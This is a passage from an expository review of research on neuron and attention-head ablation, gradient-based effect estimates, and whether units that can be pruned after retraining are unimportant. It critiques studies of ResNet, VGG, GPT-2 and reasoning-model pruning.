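The correction helped much less when the model had to recall facts, where the error stayed between 32% and 64% even with five steps. In Gemma-2-2B it was 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.6% from averaging the slope at ten points between the old activation and the new one. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the steps become finer. They agree with each other but not with the measured effects, so the first-order approximation is unlikely to be the whole problem, and it isn't clear what else is wrong.

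For MLP neurons, adding the curvature to the estimate reduced the error by 56% to 67% when the value was replaced before the neuron's nonlinear function, but only by 2% to 7% when it was replaced after. Zhang and Wang attribute the difference to the loss being close to linear in the function's output. Unit ablation normally changes that output, so error from curvature should be less of a concern for units.

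Their reliability score is useful for finding bad estimates, but it flags too many others. In a test on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. This caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. By these figures, about one in six of all the estimates was off by more than half.

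Kramár and colleagues looked for neurons that the first-order estimate misses. They used the 12-billion-weight Pythia model and a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, and replaced activations with those from a similar prompt about Beijing. They describe two causes of underestimates, saturated attention and cancellation. Saturated attention affects only the inputs to attention heads, so cancellation is the main cause for neurons.

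They examined the three neurons with the worst underestimates among those corrected by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, so later layers were cancelling most of it. The third had no direct effect, which suggests that its effects through different later layers were cancelling each other.

Such misses were a small minority. Making first-order estimates and checking them with real replacement still took less compute to find the most influential neurons than other methods, such as replacing random subsets. Cancellation also varies from prompt to prompt, so averaging over many prompts makes a serious miss less likely.

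### Estimating first and removing afterwards

Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to decide which units to test. The experimenter ranks all the units by the size of the estimate, then measures each unit's effect directly, starting from the top. For the 458,752 MLP units of Llama-3.1-8B, testing the top 1,024 takes about 1/450 as many runs as testing them all. The experimenter will find out which of the tested units had estimates that were too high, but will miss any important unit whose estimate was too low for it to be tested.

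To estimate how much a search may have missed, Kramár and colleagues replace random subsets of all the units. For each unit outside the top group, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. With enough subsets, a statistical test on these differences can show, for example, with 99% confidence that no untested unit has an effect above a certain size. The calculation assumes that the effects of units roughly add up, so it is least reliable where units can substitute for one another.

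An estimate is enough for narrowing down hundreds of thousands of units, or for choosing units to prune when the experimenter recalculates the scores and checks the loss along the way. Estimates are also safer when the replacement value is close to the original activation. With only a few hundred candidates, there is little reason to estimate, because ablating each one takes a single forward pass per example.

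Experimenters need to actually remove a unit to support any claim about it, especially the claim that it doesn't matter, because saturation or cancellation can also produce an estimated score near zero. To support a claim about a group, they need to remove all its members at once.

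## Is a unit that can be pruned therefore unimportant?

A network can depend heavily on a unit and still do without it after retraining. Ablation keeps everything else fixed, so it measures what the intact network loses when the unit is removed. Pruning followed by retraining measures how well a smaller network can perform once the remaining weights have adjusted. The two measurements can rank the same units in opposite orders.

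### Before and after adjustment

The three-unit network outputs min(1, h1 + h2) + 0.3 h3, plus a bias that starts at 0. Suppose again that units 1 and 2 equal 1 on every input, while unit 3 equals 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest. The targets are the intact network's outputs. The table gives the average squared error immediately after a removal and after training has found the best bias.

| Units removed | Loss straight away | Best bias | Loss with that bias |
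|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |

Removing units 1 and 2 initially raises the loss about 22 times as much as removing unit 3. But together, they only supplied a constant, which a bias of 1 replaces exactly. Unit 3 was the only unit that varied between inputs. Without it, the network can't distinguish the two kinds of input, so even the best bias only halves the loss.

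Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates how much the error increases when a single weight is removed and the remaining weights are adjusted to compensate. Self-repair, by contrast, is already included in the ablation effect, because it happens during the same run and changes no weights.

If retraining finds the best weights, it can't raise the loss on its own training data, since it could leave the weights unchanged. So a unit with no ablation effect can also be pruned without raising the loss, as long as no other unit is removed and the data and loss function stay the same. But a unit that can be pruned without raising the loss may still have an ablation effect. For example, zeroing the earlier unit that always outputs 5 stops the next unit from passing on any signal, but changing the next unit's bias fully compensates for the removal.

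### What retraining restores

Retraining has been part of pruning from the beginning. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network until it performed well enough, removed the least relevant units, and repeated the two steps. They did this partly so that the network could learn with spare hidden units, which they would remove later.

Meyes and colleagues tested how far a damaged network can recover, using VGG-19, an image classifier with 16 convolutional layers. They picked the two layers where removing filters did the most harm, zeroed 25% of the filters in one of them, and retrained the network with the layers before the damage frozen. After one pass through the training images, top-5 accuracy (the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses) was within 1 percentage point of its original value.

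In one of the two layers, the immediate damage differed by up to 30 points depending on which filters were removed, but the recovered accuracy hardly differed. For those filters, the ablation effect was therefore almost useless for predicting how well the network would do after retraining.

Meyes and colleagues also removed filters in repeated rounds, retraining after each, until about 80% of the layer was gone. Top-5 accuracy still recovered to within 4 points of the original. The recovery is impressive, but they pruned only one layer at a time, and top-5 accuracy is a lenient measure.

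Language models have recovered less fully from pruning. Siam and colleagues fine-tuned their maths and code models after removing the units that responded least selectively to the target task. The table shows accuracy at the heaviest pruning, which removed about 35% of the MLP units.

| Model | Original | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7 billion weights | 94.5% | 57.9% | 73.8% |
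| Maths, 1.5 billion | 84.0% | 22.4% | 51.3% |
| Code, 7 billion | 85.4% | 43.3% | 68.3% |
| Code, 1.5 billion | 62.8% | 6.7% | 31.1% |

Fine-tuning recovered between 43% and 59% of the lost accuracy. These figures may understate how much it can recover, because Siam and colleagues trained only small added matrices, for two passes through about 7,000 examples. But the original models did not get this extra training on the target task, so part of the gain may come from the training itself rather than from repair.

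Accuracy before fine-tuning again did not reliably predict accuracy afterwards. Removing 5% of the units from the smaller code model left it at 47.6%, and fine-tuning raised this only to 48.8%. Removing 15% left it at 38.4%, but fine-tuning raised this to 51.2%. The nine-point gap in accuracy immediately after pruning therefore disappeared with fine-tuning. The final difference is only four problems out of 164, which is too small to show that heavier pruning is better.

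### Does it matter which units go?

If retraining can repair so much, a careful choice of units may be unnecessary. In *Recovering from Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) compared several pruning scores with random choice. Their VGG-16 network classified 69% of ImageNet test images correctly before pruning. They pruned it one layer at a time, from last to first, fine-tuning briefly after each layer and for longer at the end. The table gives the final accuracy after removing half the filters in every layer.

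| How they chose the filters | Fine-tuned on a tenth of the images | Fine-tuned on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.9% | 67.0% |
| Smallest weights | 59.3% | 67.6% |
| Lowest average activation | 57.0% | 66.6% |
| Smallest gradient | 54.3% | 66.6% |

Choosing filters at random worked about as well as the careful methods, and the differences nearly vanished when all the images were used. In the 50-layer network ResNet-50, random choice did slightly better than removing the filters with the smallest weights. It also did well when Mittal and colleagues pruned VGG-16 for just 52 of the 1,000 classes. After they removed half the filters, random choice gave 82.0% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for a score designed to keep the filters that mattered to those classes.

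One explanation may be that the scores are poor. Mittal and colleagues did not test activation times gradient, the score that best predicted measured ablation effects in the 2016 tests by Molchanov and colleagues. Outside the first four layers, random removal caused no more immediate damage than the other methods, so the filters chosen by score were not especially harmless. A better score might have beaten random choice, at least before fine-tuning.

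The experiment shows that the remaining filters could learn to take over, not that the removed filters were unimportant. If almost any random half of the filters can be removed, then every filter belongs to some half that can be removed. If that made a filter unimportant, all the filters would be unimportant, but the network needs some of them. The remaining filters could also compensate only up to a point. After 75% of the filters were removed and the network was fine-tuned on a tenth of the images, accuracy was only 41.5% with random choice and 43.6% with the best score.

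### Starting again from random weights

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) replaced the surviving weights of pruned networks with new random ones and trained the networks from scratch. For six pruning methods that remove whole channels or larger parts, the retrained network usually matched or beat the pruned and fine-tuned one. A 34-layer network scored 73.3% on ImageNet before pruning. One pruned version reached 72.6% after fine-tuning, while a network of the same shape reached 73.0% when trained from scratch.

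Liu and colleagues concluded that the shape of the pruned network mattered more than the weights it inherited. In VGG-16, a pruning method that compares channels across layers kept nearly all of the 128 channels in the third layer but only about 48 of the 512 in the eleventh, and these numbers barely changed over five runs. Networks with such shapes, trained from scratch, needed about a fifth as many weights as evenly thinned networks to reach the same accuracy. In these networks, pruning served to identify how many units each layer needed. The advantage often disappeared in more modern designs, where pruning tended to thin all parts of the network about equally.

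In one clear exception, Liu and colleagues found that the inherited weights did help when they pruned single weights instead of channels on ImageNet. ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights removed scored 76.1% after fine-tuning and 74.9% when trained from scratch.

Later work has overturned much of the result for channels. Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned with the lowest learning rate (the size of each training step) from the original training. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) fine-tuned the same kind of 34-layer network for longer or at a higher learning rate, and beat the best from-scratch results that Liu and colleagues had reported. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) confirms that pruning has an advantage over training from scratch when the fine-tuning learning rate is larger, but mostly has none otherwise. In its own comparison, *A Survey on Deep Neural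 Network Pruning* (2023) also found fine-tuning generally better, and clearly better on ImageNet.

The weights a pruned network inherits from the original help somewhat, but a network that starts without them can perform almost as well. So it is risky to infer that a unit is important because it survived in a pruned network that performs well.

The choice of units also seems to matter more in reasoning models than it did in VGG-16. Jing and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *ReCal*, that removed MLP units making up a quarter of the weights of Qwen3-8B. With a standard score, accuracy on a hard mathematics competition fell from 61.4% to 2.2%, and retraining brought it back to 41.7%. Calculating the same score on the model's own answers, with more weight on places where pruning did the most damage, gave an accuracy of 25.7% before retraining and 48.5% after it. The choice of units therefore still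 made a difference of almost 7 points after retraining, and neither version fully recovered.

### Damage that average scores miss

Pruning may change a network's individual answers even when its accuracy stays the same, as compression did in the language models Dutta and colleagues studied. To find the affected images, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) compares the most common label each image gets from many networks trained with pruning and from many trained without it. If the two labels differ, pruning has changed how networks of this kind typically classify the image.

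Suppose 18 of 30 unpruned networks label a picture "wolf" and 17 of 30 pruned ones label it "dog". The picture counts as affected because the most common label changed, whichever label is right. The method compares the most common labels because two networks trained from different starting weights disagree on some images even without pruning. It doesn't use the correct labels, so it also works on unlabelled images, but the images it counts as affected can include some that pruning helped the networks get right.

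Pruning can cause damage that the accuracy score doesn't measure. In the larger maths model of Siam and colleagues, removing 15% of the units left accuracy at 89.2%, but the share of answers that ended in endless repetition or failed to stop rose from 0.5% to 16.9%. With 30% removed, accuracy was still 68.7%, although 99.7% of the answers had this fault. The model often wrote a complete solution and then kept going. Fine-tuning reduced the share of answers with the fault to 22.8%.

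The reasoning model pruned by Jing and colleagues is a milder example. Removing the lowest-scoring units reduced its accuracy on simple maths problems only from 87.6% to 85.7%, but doubled the average length of its reasoning, from 386 to 799 tokens. Although each token took about a fifth less computation, the pruned model used more computation in total because it wrote twice as many tokens.

*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) examines whether pruning damages a known mechanism in GPT-2 small. It uses a name-retrieval task in which the model has to name the person who receives something, not the giver. Earlier research had identified 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for this ability, including some that copy the right name to the output. Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30%, 50% or 70% of the heads or of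 the MLP neurons, chosen either at random or by the size of their weights, and did not retrain the model.

Removing 30% of the neurons by weight size left all 26 heads in place, but accuracy on the task fell from 94.8% to 17.7%. Guessing between the two names would give about 50%, so the model was systematically choosing the wrong one. One of the copying heads gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one. The head still copied whatever it attended to, but the removed neurons had supplied information it needed to find the right name. Removing 70% of the neurons raised accuracy to 42.2%, probably because the model could no longer tell the names apart well enough to choose the wrong one consistently.

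This model had a better perplexity on simple stories (74.6) than one that had lost 30% of its heads at random (140.1), but the second model got the names right more often, at 36.4%. So perplexity can be a poor guide to which abilities have survived, and checking that the important heads are still there doesn't guarantee that they work.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka overstate their case when they describe the failure as invisible to accuracy tests. Pruning raised perplexity more than sixfold from 11.5, and a score of 17.7% on the task itself is hard to overlook. They also contradict themselves about which neurons they removed. They describe removing the neurons with the smallest weights first, but explain the result as if they had removed those with the largest. If they did remove the smallest, a common pruning rule selected neurons that were, as a group, very important to the model, whereas the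 result would be much less surprising if they removed the largest.

Which parts of a model can be removed with little loss of accuracy also depends on the task. A second task was to choose a year later than one given in the sentence. Removing 30% of the neurons by weight size reduced accuracy on this task from 94.0% to 0.2%, but removing 30% of the heads by the same rule reduced it to 66.1%. GPT-2 does most of this task in its MLP layers.

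### Spare weights that protect nothing

If prunable units were a reserve that protects a network from damage, pruning them should make the network more fragile. In 1991, Segee and Carter tested this in *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*, using small networks that had learned to output the sine of their input. They trained pairs of networks from identical starting weights. They trained one of each pair normally and pruned the other with Mozer and Smolensky's method, removing its least relevant unit after every 500 passes through the data. Afterwards they set each weight to zero in turn.

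In the pair of networks described in detail, the unpruned network had 180 weights and the pruned one 62, but the larger network was no more robust to losing a weight. Zeroing any one of several weights in the larger network could raise the error by at least 0.707, which is as large as the error from answering 0 for every input. The weights that survived pruning corresponded almost one to one with weights in the unpruned network, and nearly all of the unpruned network's other weights were small.

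The extra weights could be removed because the network hardly used them, and for the same reason they couldn't compensate for the loss of weights that do a lot. The backup heads in GPT-2 small, by contrast, do compensate when the main heads are removed. Removing either kind of component can look harmless, but only removing the backup heads makes the network more fragile.

The larger network does have one advantage, because a random fault is more likely to hit a weight that doesn't matter. Segee and Carter measured the harm from each loss, not the chance that a random fault would do harm. Their networks were also tiny and learned a single smooth curve, so the result shows only that extra weights don't automatically provide protection. The convolutional networks that Morcos and colleagues trained with batch normalisation tolerated many removals.

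### Units that seem harmful

Some removals improve a network, which suggests that certain units do harm. Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025), in *C-SWAP*, built a pruning method on this possibility. They remove a unit's outgoing connections and measure the relative change in the probability of the correct class:

effect = average over images of (probability without the unit − probability with it) / probability with it

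A statistical test on each class then checks whether the change is larger than chance would explain. A unit is neutral if the change isn't significant for any class. If the change is significant for at least one class, the unit is critical when its average effect is negative and detrimental when its average effect is positive.

| Network | Critical | Neutral | Detrimental |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 1.5% | 22.4% |
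| ResNet-50 | 65.5% | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 79.4% | 8.4% | 12.3% |
| Vision transformer | 44.6% | 32.3% | 23.2% |

The method works through the layers from the output back to the input and deletes each neutral or detrimental unit as soon as it finds it. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it removed up to half of the weights without fine-tuning or any loss of accuracy. Deleting units along the way was essential, because accuracy fell much sooner when Bauvin and colleagues instead ranked all the units once, in the intact network.

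The method clearly finds units that a network can lose, but the share of detrimental units is less certain. Each network had ten classes, and the test for each class had a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, at least one would flag an effect about 40% of the time for a unit with no real effect on any class. Bauvin and colleagues accept more false alarms to protect units that matter to a single class.

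The relative measure also gives a lot of weight to images that the network already gets wrong. Suppose removing a unit lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.45 on one image and raises it from 0.01 to 0.03 on another. The relative changes are −50% and +200%, which average to +75%, so the unit looks detrimental even though it adds 0.45 to the correct probability on the first image and subtracts only 0.02 on the second. Units are also deleted as the labelling proceeds, so each label describes a unit's effect in a partly pruned network, which may differ from its effect in the original.

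Even a unit that increases the error may be worth keeping. Suppose the correct output is 1, and the only active unit has an activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3. The squared error is (3 − 1)² = 4. Removing the unit lowers the output to 0 and the error to 1, so its ablation effect is −3. But reducing its weight to 1 would bring the error down to 0. The unit carried useful information but its weight was too large, and retraining can correct the weight only if the unit is still there.

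### Pruning for a different purpose

Whether a unit is dispensable also depends on what people want from the network. Jing and colleagues targeted neurons that were more active in long solutions than in short ones, and describe them as "not redundant as parameters". The typical targeted neuron scored near the middle of its layer, well above the cut-off for pruning.

This choice changed only 5.3% of the pruned neurons. Compared with ordinary pruning, it shortened the model's reasoning by 8% on simple maths problems and by 3% on harder ones, with almost no change in accuracy. It made no difference to length on competition problems. After Jing and colleagues then trained both pruned models to prefer short solutions, the model without the targeted neurons used 8% to 22% fewer tokens than the other, depending on the test, and its accuracy was within half a point of the other's.

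Any change to the long solutions counts as damage when measured by KL divergence from the original model. But a shorter solution with the same answer is an improvement for someone who pays for each token. Whether these neurons are worth keeping can therefore depend on the purpose.

The role of these neurons is less clear. Jing and colleagues examined 224 of those with the strongest preference for long solutions. Only about a quarter had a word such as "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, among the five tokens that contributed most to that preference. Most were more active throughout long solutions. They could be producing the extra reasoning or responding to it. Solutions became shorter after pruning, which suggests that at least some of these neurons help produce the extra reasoning. However, the effect was small before the extra training, and the experiment covered one model with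 one training run per version.
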